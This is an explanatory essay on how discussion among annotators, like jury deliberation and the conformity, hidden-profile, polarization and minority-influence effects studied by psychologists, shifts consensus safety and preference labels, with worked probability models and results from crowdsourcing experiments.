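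Two annotators marked the cleaning-products answer safe and one marked it harmful. Under that guideline, the dissenter could ask whether the others were certain that nobody would use the list to make a toxic gas. They could hardly say yes, so the panel might settle on "unsafe". If two annotators had marked the answer harmful instead, the one who marked it safe would have had to establish that certainty alone. Discussion under such a rule could push labels towards "unsafe" even if each annotator applied the rule sincerely.

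This is only an analogy, and none of the jury studies tested annotators. A project can also have good reason for the imbalance if, like a criminal court, it considers one kind of mistake much worse than the other. The imbalance becomes a problem if someone later reads the labels as a neutral record of what annotators thought.

### Unanimous and majority verdicts

Requiring annotators to agree on a label is something like requiring a unanimous verdict, while letting them talk and then counting their votes is closer to accepting a majority verdict. Experiments with mock juries show that the choice of rule affects the discussion. According to Devine and colleagues, juries that don't need unanimity generally finish sooner, vote fewer times and hang less often. They also tend to stop talking once they have enough votes. The rule appears to have little effect on the verdict itself, and may affect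 it only when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced.

Mock jurors might stop deliberating early because nothing is at stake. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, could check this against real deliberations because the Arizona Supreme Court allowed them to film 50 civil juries between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members, and any six could return a verdict. Thirty-three juries were unanimous, 16 outvoted at least one holdout on some part of the verdict, and one failed to reach a verdict.

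Most of the juries argued seriously about the evidence, and some kept trying to persuade a dissenter whose vote they didn't need. On one jury, seven members urged the eighth, who wanted a higher award for the plaintiff, to accept their figure, and they applauded when she finally did. Other juries ended the argument because they didn't need the dissenter's vote. After one juror disagreed with the rest about who had caused a car accident, the foreperson asked the bailiff whether that juror still had to stay. He did, so the foreperson told him, "All right, no offense, but we are going to ignore you." The juror spoke only occasionally after that.

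A jury can lose useful information when it doesn't need every juror's agreement to reach a verdict. In one case about a dangerous condition on a property, most jurors thought the owner wasn't liable because he hadn't believed the condition was dangerous. The holdout correctly pointed out that the owner's belief didn't matter under the judge's instruction. But the jurors stopped discussing the instruction after a vote showed that the majority had enough support. If they had needed the holdout's agreement, they might have asked the judge to explain the instruction.

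Diamond and colleagues found no sign that the Arizona holdouts were unreasonable, although supporters of majority verdicts sometimes argue that such verdicts protect juries from unreasonable people. None of the holdouts justified their position with a misremembered fact or a misunderstanding of the law, and most disagreed with the majority about which witnesses to believe. The trial judges, who recorded their own preferred verdicts while the juries were still deliberating, agreed with the majority in eight of the divided cases and with the holdouts in six. When juries were unanimous, the judges agreed with them about 80% of the time. These figures suggest that the outvoted positions deserved an answer, though they don't show that the holdouts were right in six cases, because judges can be wrong too.

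Jurors rated their deliberations on a seven-point scale:

| Question | Outvoted holdouts | Majority on divided juries | Members of unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How influential were you? | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| How open-minded were the others? | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly did the jury consider everyone's views? | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Disappointment could explain the holdouts' low scores, but not why the winners on divided juries also thought their discussions less thorough than members of unanimous juries did. Another possible explanation is that, since all 50 juries worked under the same rule, the unanimous ones may have had cases or members that made agreement easier. Jurors in both groups rated their cases as similarly close and difficult, which makes this less likely. Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomly assigned mock juries to different rules.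 Juries that needed only eight or ten votes out of twelve rated their discussions as less thorough and their members as less open-minded.

Diamond and colleagues conclude that civil courts should require unanimity. They acknowledge that the majority would probably have won most of the Arizona cases under that rule too, so their argument is mainly about whether dissenters get a proper hearing. They also expect the rule to cause few additional hung juries. In Delaware, where civil juries had to be unanimous, only 2.7% hung.

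Requiring unanimity gives the majority a reason to listen to a dissenter, but also a reason to wear the dissenter down, and the final record doesn't show which happened. This matters more for labelling than in court. Arizona's majority rule left more evidence of disagreement. When a jury divided, each juror who supported the verdict had to sign the form, so the court could see how many had not. When it was unanimous, only the foreperson signed. Even this record was incomplete, because one foreperson who disagreed with the verdict signed for the whole jury, explaining that her vote made no difference when the others had the six votes they needed.

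### When the majority is likely to be right

The majority usually wins, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which it should. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If they vote independently and each has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is 0.7, the accuracy of a majority vote rises from 78.4% with three voters, as calculated earlier, to 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

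Independence here means that, for a given correct answer, one person's mistake doesn't change the chance that another person makes one. Jurors who have all watched the same convincing but dishonest witness aren't independent in this sense, nor are annotators who have all read the same misleading guideline. Discussion before the vote can also make people's mistakes dependent. Suppose three annotators would each be right 70% of the time alone, but two of them each copy the third half the time, independently of each other. The majority is then right only 72.1% of the time, little better than one annotator alone.

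The theorem also helps interpret the jury results. If six independent jurors are each right 70% of the time and they split five to one, the lone juror is right in only about 3% of cases. The fact that lone dissenters rarely win therefore doesn't prove that groups bully them, since a group that weighed the evidence perfectly would rarely side with them either. On a panel of three with the same accuracy, a lone dissenter is right 30% of the time, so small panels that nearly always follow the majority are more likely to overrule a correct dissenter.

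None of this applies if there is no correct answer, for example when annotators report whether a joke offends them. The question then is how often a minority view should appear in the labels.

### A worked example for panels of three

Suppose 20% of annotators consider a certain type of item harmful, and a project randomly assigns three annotators to each item. The chance that exactly one of the three holds this view is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384. The chances that none, two or all three hold it can be calculated the same way. Combining these chances with a decision scheme shows how often "harmful" becomes the label.

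| Panel members who hold the view | Share of panels | Chance that a majority vote adopts it | Chance that discussion adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 0 | q |
| 2 | 9.6% | 1 | r |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |

Under majority vote, the view wins only when at least two of the three hold it, which happens on 9.6% + 0.8% = 10.4% of panels. A view held by one annotator in five thus appears in about one label in ten. If the annotators discuss each item until they agree, a lone holder persuades the other two with probability q, and a pair persuades the third member with probability r. The share of labels that express the view is then:

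0.384q + 0.096r + 0.008

If a lone annotator is equally likely to win whichever view they hold, then r = 1 − q, and the formula becomes 0.104 + 0.288q. Discussion gives the same result as voting when q is zero, and the minority view appears more often as q rises. It reaches its true share of 20% when q is 1/3, the same result as using the label of one randomly chosen panel member.

Discussion can help a minority view even though most dissenters lose, because panels with one holder of the view are four times as common as panels with two. The view therefore has many more chances to gain a label it would have lost in a vote, when a lone holder persuades the rest of the panel, than to lose one it would have won, when a pair gives in to its single opponent.

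The result assumes that a lone annotator is equally likely to win on either side, and the jury studies give reason to doubt that. Without that assumption, discussion produces more minority labels than voting only if q is greater than (1 − r)/4, meaning that a lone holder of the minority view must win more than a quarter as often as a lone opponent does.

The mock-jury figures illustrate how large this effect could be. A four-to-two split has the same proportions as two to one, although each dissenter has an ally. In mock juries that reached a verdict, two jurors who favoured acquittal won against four opponents 30.5% of the time, and two who favoured conviction won 4.2% of the time. Suppose a "when in doubt, mark unsafe" rule favoured "unsafe" as strongly as mock juries favour acquittal. If 20% of annotators thought an item unsafe, q would be 0.305 and r would be 0.958, and 21.7% of panels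 would label it unsafe. If instead 20% thought it safe, q would be 0.042 and r would be 0.695, and only 9.1% of panels would label it safe, fewer than under a majority vote. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured them on annotators.

Whether a higher share is better depends on whether the minority is right. If the 20% have misread the guidelines, discussion should correct them, and q should be close to zero. If they are the only ones who know that two cleaning products react, and they can always convince the others, q and r are both 1 and 48.8% of panels choose the correct label instead of 10.4%.

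In this example, 48% of panels start out divided, whatever the values of q and r. If the project keeps only the consensus label, all of these panels look unanimous. Even when q is 1/3 and exactly 20% of labels express the minority view, 36% of the labels that reject it come from panels where at least one member initially held it.

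## Why do people change their answers during a group discussion?

Jury research shows how often people in the minority change their votes, but verdict counts can't show why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons in laboratory experiments, mostly with volunteers who judged lines, colours, trials or imaginary election candidates. None of the experiments below tested annotators, so whatever they imply about labels is a prediction.

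### Evidence and social pressure

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), distinguished two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, people accept what someone else reports "as evidence about reality". Under normative influence, they do what others expect of them to gain approval and avoid friction. If two colleagues call the cleaning-products answer safe, the third annotator may conclude that the other two noticed something, or may not want to hold up the panel. The two influences usually occur together, but each can occur alone, as when someone voices agreement without believing it or is convinced by an opponent they have no wish to please.

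Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat with six to eight others and they took turns saying which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others secretly worked for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a false majority agreed with it 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

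Students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities added little. A lone dissenter on a three-person panel faces two opponents. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one confederate gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's.

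In interviews afterwards, students who had given the same answers gave different reasons for them. Some said they had decided that the rest of the group must be right. Others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experiment, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these motives by varying the conditions. Each of the 101 students judged two series of lines, and on 24 occasions the three other people in the group appeared to choose the same wrong line. Some students sat face to face with confederates of the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and watched lights that supposedly showed the other people's choices.

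| Condition | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on a pad that the student later wiped clean | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on paper | 1.37 |
| Face to face, after writing an answer on paper | 1.67 |

The partitions reduced errors only slightly. Students still made more errors than people do alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed largely to informational influence. However, some students hadn't realised that nobody could identify them, so they may also have felt pressure to conform.

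The prize had a much larger effect. Errors more than doubled when the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, even though a student who copied a wrong answer hurt the whole group's chances. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, compared with none in the comparison group. The students may also have trusted each other more when they all had something to win, although Deutsch and Gerard saw no reason to expect this among strangers.

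Students who first wrote their answers on paper rarely gave in to the majority. Even those who then erased their answers made fewer errors than students who had written nothing, perhaps because they found it harder to misremember their first answer. But the experimenters counted errors only when the majority was wrong, so sticking to a first answer could only help. An annotator who writes down a wrong label before a discussion may also stick to it.

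Later experiments have mostly confirmed Asch's result. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated the line task in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when students earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite a review of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%. The confederates in their own study also influenced political opinions. 72% of students supported giving trade unions more power when the confederates supported it, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it.

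The evidence on payment is less consistent. Franzen and Mader describe a small eyewitness experiment in which paying for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Deutsch and Gerard had also found that uncertainty increased errors. Their students made more errors when the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered. Those who began with this harder version averaged 5.71 errors over the whole session, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the easier one.

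When a panel discusses safety labels, it is likely to move towards the label most members chose at first, especially on borderline items. Annotators who give in to the majority on several borderline items early in a session may then give in more easily on clear ones. Paying the panel a shared bonus for accuracy could make this worse.

### What a private answer can show

A project could look for normative influence by having annotators label each item alone, discuss it and agree on a consensus label, and then label it again in private. If a dissenter accepts "safe" in the discussion but writes "harmful" afterwards, they probably agreed because of pressure or a wish to finish. If their private label is also "safe", they have probably changed their mind. Informational influence normally produces this kind of private acceptance, according to *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter on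 social psychology.

The last label has to be truly private. In another version of the line experiment, 14 students wrote their answers down while everyone else spoke aloud. They made errors 12.5% of the time, about a third of the usual rate. All but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so they may still have felt some pressure. Annotators might feel the same pressure if a manager could see whose last label differed from the consensus.

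An annotator who privately changes their mind may have heard a good reason, or may have assumed that two people were more likely to be right than one. To distinguish these causes, a project could show some annotators only their colleagues' labels and let others hear the reasons as well. It could also give everyone a new item that raises the same issue. An annotator who now understands why a list of dangerous mixtures counts as safety advice should apply that reasoning to a list of dangerous drug combinations, but one who deferred to the majority would have no new reasoning to apply.

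Experiments with real discussion are rarer than line-judging experiments. Franzen and Mader describe one in which 58 people gave their opinions on a local political issue. After a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from better arguments and how much from the presence of other people.

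Accounts from real juries suggest that persuasion and social pressure operate in the same conversation. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2010) draws on interviews with 152 jurors from California death-penalty cases. The majority typically united first, then singled out the holdouts and tried to show them where their reasoning had gone wrong. When the holdouts changed their votes, often with strong emotion, the others comforted them. One juror said, "These people were converted." Jurors' memories can't establish whether the holdouts would have described themselves that way.

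### Facts that only one member knows

People can also sincerely agree on the wrong answer because the facts they needed never came up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each member read about all of the best candidate's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The group as a whole still had every fact, and psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

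When every member had the candidates' full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each member knew only some of that candidate's good qualities, 18% of 38 groups did. In the version designed to make the same weaker candidate look best to everyone, 61% of students privately preferred that candidate before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. Private answers collected after the discussion would have shown real agreement, because they can detect a dissenter who gave in to pressure but not a panel that sincerely agrees on a mistake.

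Simple probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a chance p of remembering a fact they read, the chance that at least one of them remembers it is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ if all four read it, but only p if just one did. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) found that its students remembered about 33% of what they had read. At that rate, the group has an 80% chance of hearing a shared fact and a 33% chance of hearing an unshared one, even if everyone mentions everything they remember.

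Lightle and colleagues repeated the candidate task but paid students for choosing well. Only two of 18 groups found the best candidate from memory, compared with all 12 groups that could keep their notes. The researchers then shortened the profiles so that students could remember about 85% of the facts. Groups still succeeded only 35% of the time, although the researchers' model predicted 78%. They attributed most of the gap to memory errors, which the rest of the group can't correct when only one person read the fact.

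Hidden profiles may still be a threat to annotation despite the result with notes, even though the chatbot's answer stays on the screen. The groups with notes were filling in a checklist and had a known formula for the best candidate. Annotators have no list of what their colleagues might know, so if one of them happens to know that two cleaning products react, the others won't know to ask about it.

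Talking for longer may not improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. How well members know each other may matter too. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the correct suspect in a crime when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when individual members held the critical clues.

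Crowd workers on a panel are usually strangers, so their consensus labels will probably often leave out a risk that only one of them could recognise, particularly when the other two agree quickly. The same could happen to a preference label if only one annotator can tell that the better-written answer contains a false claim.

### When discussion makes a panel more extreme

Discussion can push people who already lean one way further in that direction, even without any pressure. This is called group polarization. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven arguments for one option and four for another. Each of three people knows all four arguments for the second option but only five of the seven for the first, so each starts with a slight preference for the first. One of those five is an argument the other two haven't heard. Once they have shared everything, each knows all seven arguments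 for the first option and the same four for the second, and all three are more convinced.

Peer pressure can add to this effect if people want to show that they support what the group values. Sunstein (2007), in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, attributes polarization to both pooled information and peer pressure.

The largest experiment relevant to severity ratings concerns punitive damages, money that a civil jury makes a defendant pay as punishment. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 3,000 citizens in more than 500 mock juries. Jurors recorded their individual judgments before deliberating. The juries then systematically awarded more than their median jurors had first chosen. The researchers attribute this to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

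Schkade and colleagues found that deliberation raised high ratings of how severely to punish the defendant and lowered low ones. It also made the dollar awards more erratic. *Punitive Damages*, a later book based on more than 600 mock juries, reports that juries tended to agree in their moral judgments of the defendant's conduct even though their awards were unpredictable. So people may agree on how bad something is but still have trouble turning that judgment into a number, especially on a scale with no upper limit.

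Polarization depends on how people run the discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a Colorado experiment in which liberal groups moved further left after talking and conservative groups moved further right. But they cite newer work in which like-minded groups became less polarized when the discussion had a suitable structure.

Suppose three annotators rate an answer's harmfulness 6, 7 and 7 on a ten-point scale. Their average is 6.7, but if discussion polarizes them, they might agree on about 8. If they began at 2, 3 and 3, they might settle on 2. A dataset of consensus ratings would then contain more extreme scores than the annotators' first ratings, and "slightly better" preference labels could become "much better". Binary safety labels would show less of this effect, since a panel that already leans towards "harmful" has no stronger label to choose. Safety ratings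 might also drift upwards in general, as the dollar awards did, if it's easier to think of ways someone could misuse an answer than to rule them out.

### A dissenter who doesn't waver

A minority can also influence a majority. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates. The other members said "green" 8.4% of the time when both confederates called every slide green, but only about 1% of the time when the confederates did so for two-thirds of the slides. Moscovici argued that a minority that never changes its answer looks confident, which makes the majority wonder what the minority has seen.

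The minority influenced people's private judgements more than their public answers. In a later test, participants working alone classified shades between blue and green as one or the other, and those who had heard the consistent minority called more of them green. The effect was stronger in groups that had not publicly agreed with the minority. Normative influence, by contrast, changes what people say in public but not what they privately think.

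Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) had people look for a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones. Those who heard a majority's answers tended to copy them, while those who heard a minority's answers found more of the correct answers that nobody had mentioned.

Some stronger claims about minority influence have weaker support. Moscovici and Personnaz reported in 1980 that a minority could alter the afterimage participants saw after looking at a coloured slide, which would mean the minority had changed what people perceived. In 1998, Robin Martin published a series of attempted replications that did not reproduce the original pattern. The influence in the 1969 experiment was also small, since participants still called more than 90% of the slides blue.

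For annotation, this predicts that a consistent dissenter will seldom change the consensus label on the item under discussion, but will influence how the other two annotators later label similar items alone. If one annotator argues all week that lists of dangerous mixtures are harmful, the others' independent labels may move towards "harmful" even though the dissenter lost every discussion. A project that measured influence only by who won each discussion would miss this effect.

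### Answers that a dissenter can prove

Whether a correct minority persuades the group depends heavily on the kind of question. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished questions with a demonstrable answer, such as mathematics problems, from matters of judgment or taste. An answer is demonstrable if the group accepts the same standard of correctness and has enough information to apply it. Mistaken members must also be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. In Laughlin and Ellis's 1986 experiments with mathematics problems, one correct member was generally enough for the group to answer correctly.

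*Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998) tested students on a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

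Only 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, but 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member would have solved it alone, the expected rate would be 38% for groups of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% for groups of six. The groups did better than that, so some must have worked out the answer together. Majority pressure can't explain the result, since most people start with the wrong answer.

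On matters of judgment, groups usually side with the majority. In Stasser and Titus's study, a candidate who began with three of a group's four votes won 24 times out of 25, even though many of the groups had enough information to see that another candidate was better.

Discussion should therefore affect the two parts of the cleaning-products item differently. A dissenter who says that the chatbot named the wrong gas can look up the reaction and show the others, but one who says that the chatbot shouldn't provide such a list has no comparable evidence. In the model of three-person panels above, q was the chance that a lone annotator persuades the other two. It should be close to 1 for factual errors that are easy to check and much lower for disputes about acceptable risk. It should also be close to 1 for preference labels when one annotator can run two pieces of code and show that only one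 works. But if annotators earn a fixed fee per item and have a minute for each, the dissenter may not have time to prove anything.

### Who gets heard

Dissenters who can prove their point still won't persuade a group that doesn't let them speak or listen to them. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into groups of five to decide how a society should distribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the decision needed unanimity or a majority. Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that needed unanimity, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

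A likely reason is that unanimity gives a small minority a veto, so the others have to listen to it, while majority rule lets the larger side decide. On a three-person panel with one woman, requiring a consensus label should give her more influence than letting the panel vote after talking. Requiring consensus may not help women on panels where they are the majority. But income distribution is a political question, and women and men might participate more equally when discussing a factual one, such as whether a chatbot has named the right gas.

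People can also respond differently to the same argument depending on who makes it. In *One Angry Woman* (2015), Salerno and Peter-Hagene had 210 students take part in what they thought was an online jury discussion of a murder case. The other five jurors were scripted. Four agreed with the student, and one holdout with a man's or a woman's name argued for the opposite verdict. Students became less confident in their own verdict when an angry holdout had a man's name, but more confident when the same words came from a holdout with a woman's name. Holdouts who expressed fear or no emotion had no effect.

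Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay found in a 2019 follow-up that anger reduced the influence of women but not of men, and of Black holdouts but not of white ones. Both studies measured reactions to written messages, and the students never had to reach agreement with a real person. If the same pattern holds among annotators who can see each other's names, a woman who objects angrily to a "safe" label will change fewer labels than a man who makes the same objection. Hiding names might reduce the difference, unless annotators guess who is writing.

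The mix of people in a group can also affect what they say before anyone disagrees. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Samuel Sommers (2006) showed 29 six-person mock juries the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 50 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white juries. The mixed juries also discussed more case facts and made about four factual errors each, compared with seven for the all-white juries.

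White jurors as well as Black jurors contributed to the improvement. White jurors on mixed juries mentioned more facts and made fewer errors than white jurors on all-white juries. Before deliberation began, about a third of them thought the defendant was guilty, compared with half of the white jurors on all-white juries. Just knowing who would be in the discussion seems to have made them consider the case differently. This was one trial in which race was an obvious issue, so the effect may be smaller for other subjects.

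When labeling racist content for safety, racially mixed panels are predicted to check the text more carefully than all-white panels and make fewer factual mistakes about it. The two kinds of panel may also give different labels before discussion starts. If annotators know who they will be talking to, the labels they write alone may already reflect the group.

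## When does discussion make labels more accurate?

The people in those experiments weren't labelling data. A smaller group of studies had annotators argue about items with a known answer, so the researchers could count the correct labels before and after the discussion.

Discussion takes longer than asking one more person, so it should produce more accurate labels. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a benchmark on story similarity, two annotators labelled each item, and a third decided when they split. The organisers estimated that each annotator was right 78% of the time. When two annotators agree, their label should be right almost 92% of the time. When they split, their answers cancel out, so the label is only as reliable as the third annotator, at 78%. The real accuracy on split items is probably lower, since annotators split more often on hard items.

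Whether discussion can do better than that depends partly on how many disagreements come from mistakes. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether a fact-checking note also applied to a new social media post. They disagreed on 48 of 186 pairs. The researchers attributed 13 of these disagreements to reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a keyword, and 14 to doubt about whether the post made a factual claim that the note addressed. The other 21 involved ambiguity or differences in interpretation and background knowledge. The annotators resolved all 48 by discussion. One annotator can show the other a missed keyword, but there was no outside check on whether they reached the right answer for the other 35 pairs.

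### Showing workers an opposing argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested whether paid online workers would correct their mistakes after reading an argument from someone who disagreed. The workers had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules for this are not obvious. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country they serve, but someone who only works in a city doesn't count as having lived there. The study used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

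In MicroTalk, a worker first answers the question, then may be asked to justify the answer, and then may see an argument for the opposite answer and get a chance to reconsider. The software stores each argument and shows it to later workers, so the workers never talk to each other.

In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 went through all three steps, and 71% of their final answers were right. But workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before they read any opposing argument, which accounts for more than half of the 12-point gain. Writing a reason perhaps made them think harder. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the extra work had driven some weaker workers away.

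Opposing arguments can also make labels less accurate. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. The researchers later wrote some arguments themselves, and workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading them, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. Yet the share of changes that ended on the right answer was about the same for both.

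To reduce this problem, the researchers selected workers whose own justifications scored as complex on a standard readability formula. Among these workers, reconsidering raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. The full system, which combined this filter with a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight, reached 84%. For the same money but without arguments, a simple majority vote reached 58% and the weighted method 64%.

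Voting did badly because most workers made the same mistake on the same sentences, so hiring more of them didn't help. Discussion can help most in such cases, because a correct minority that would be outvoted may be able to persuade the others.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stored arguments with live chat. Its software paired workers who had given different answers so that they could question each other's reasoning. Afterwards, it could pair either worker with someone else who still disagreed. On 23 hard sentences about where people had lived, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among the 12 who read stored arguments.

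In a second test, 12 workers solved seven word puzzles, each with about seven to ten possible answers. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% (56 of 84 answers) to 98.8% (83 of 84).

These conditions were favourable, and a typical annotation project may have none of them. Workers had to pass a test on the rules before taking part, and they practised telling good arguments from bad ones. Each rule about the sentences had a short name that workers could cite in a chat. In the puzzle task, workers also earned a bonus for holding the right answer at the end of a discussion.

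Live discussion is also slow. Each chat about a sentence took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and responding to a stored argument. Chen and colleagues think argument is probably unnecessary for most training data, where money may be better spent on a larger number of imperfect labels. They recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

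Discussion would be more useful if it also improved labels on items nobody discussed, but there is little evidence that it does. At the end of Chen and colleagues' study, workers independently answered a few new questions about sentences. Those who had chatted got 73.9% right, compared with 69.3% for those who had read stored arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither, but the differences were not statistically significant. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which contains contributions to citizen consultations, the researchers met with four of their five annotators a third of the way through the work. Median accuracy on one part of the task then rose from 63% to 77%, but the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. The annotators had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group that went without a meeting.

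### Talking compared with a second look

People may correct a label after a discussion simply because they looked at the item again or learned that others disagreed. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) separated these explanations in the most detailed experiment on annotator discussion so far.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, annotators decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived, or died, in a place. Official guidelines settle many of these items, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known answer. In the second, annotators decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. Sarcasm has no agreed definition, and the researchers chose 40 short reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two.

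The main version of the experiment had 316 workers and four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten items alone, gave a confidence level and highlighted the words that supported each answer.
2. The software put workers into panels of three with exactly one dissenter on each disputed item. Under invented names, they explained their labels in a group chat, where everyone had to write at least one comment.
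3. They returned for a second round of chat. Each worker then gave a final answer in private, choosing one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
4. They saw one another's final answers and said why they thought the panel had or hadn't agreed.

Two smaller groups did not chat. In one, 24 workers just reconsidered their answers. In the other, 26 workers saw how their panel had voted before reconsidering. Only the main group heard reasons, so comparing the groups comes close to showing whether workers were persuaded by their colleagues or just deferred to them.

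On the sentences with known answers, workers who talked were significantly more accurate than workers in either of the other groups, and more accurate than workers had been at the start. Workers who only took a second look did not improve significantly, whether or not they saw the votes. So the gain seems to have come from the discussion. But the comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from looking again.

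The researchers' scoring method may also have made discussion look more helpful than it was. They measured accuracy with the F1-score, which combines the share of a worker's "yes" labels that were right with the share of true cases the worker found. They left out every answer that a worker had changed to "irresolvable". Suppose a worker has six right answers and four wrong ones, and changes two of the wrong ones to "irresolvable". The worker's share of right answers rises from 60% (six of ten) to 75% (six of eight), even though the worker hasn't corrected anything. Such changes were uncommon, but nobody has reported how much they affected the result.

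The scores also measure individual workers' answers after discussion, not consensus labels. Workers didn't have to agree, so the experiment supports letting annotators talk and then answer privately. It doesn't show that requiring agreement would have worked as well.

### Which disagreements the panels resolved

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved when every remaining member of the panel privately chose the same label. They found that panels were less likely to agree when members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Among panels that agreed on a sentence with a known answer, the label was more likely to be right if members thought the cause was missing context, and less likely if they thought the item needed an expert. But members chose these explanations after the discussion, so some panels may have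 called an item subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

Panels whose members participated more equally were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did agree. The researchers measured equality by dividing the number of words written by the panel's quietest member by the number written by its most talkative member. According to their statistical model, a panel with a ratio of 0.75 had about half the odds of agreeing that a panel with a ratio of 0.25 had. Its odds of being right when it agreed were less than a fifth as high, although that second estimate is very imprecise.

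The researchers didn't assign panels to talk more or less equally, so they can't tell whether equal participation caused the worse results or just came with harder items. If a worker has overlooked a rule, someone can explain it in three sentences and the worker can agree, which produces a correct label even though one person wrote most of the discussion. A hard item may keep everyone writing. The result therefore doesn't mean that a project should encourage one person to dominate.

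The sarcasm task has no correct answers, so it can't show whether discussion improved accuracy. It does show that agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm than about the sentences, but when they discussed their disagreements, they reached agreement slightly more often on sarcasm, though the difference wasn't significant. Anyone who judged the discussions by the share of disputes they settled would have rated the two tasks about equally, even though the panels had official guidelines for only one of them.

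### Did the design prevent groupthink?

Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their design discouraged groupthink, meaning blindly following the majority. They looked at 136 panels that began split two to one and counted how many ended with everyone choosing the majority's label. That number was not significantly different from the number that ended any other way (p = 0.44), and the researchers took this as confirmation that the two outcomes were equally likely.

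A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two things are equal. The reported test statistic corresponds to a split of 73 to 63, in one direction or the other. With a sample this size, the true share of panels that adopt the majority's label could be from about 38% to 62%.

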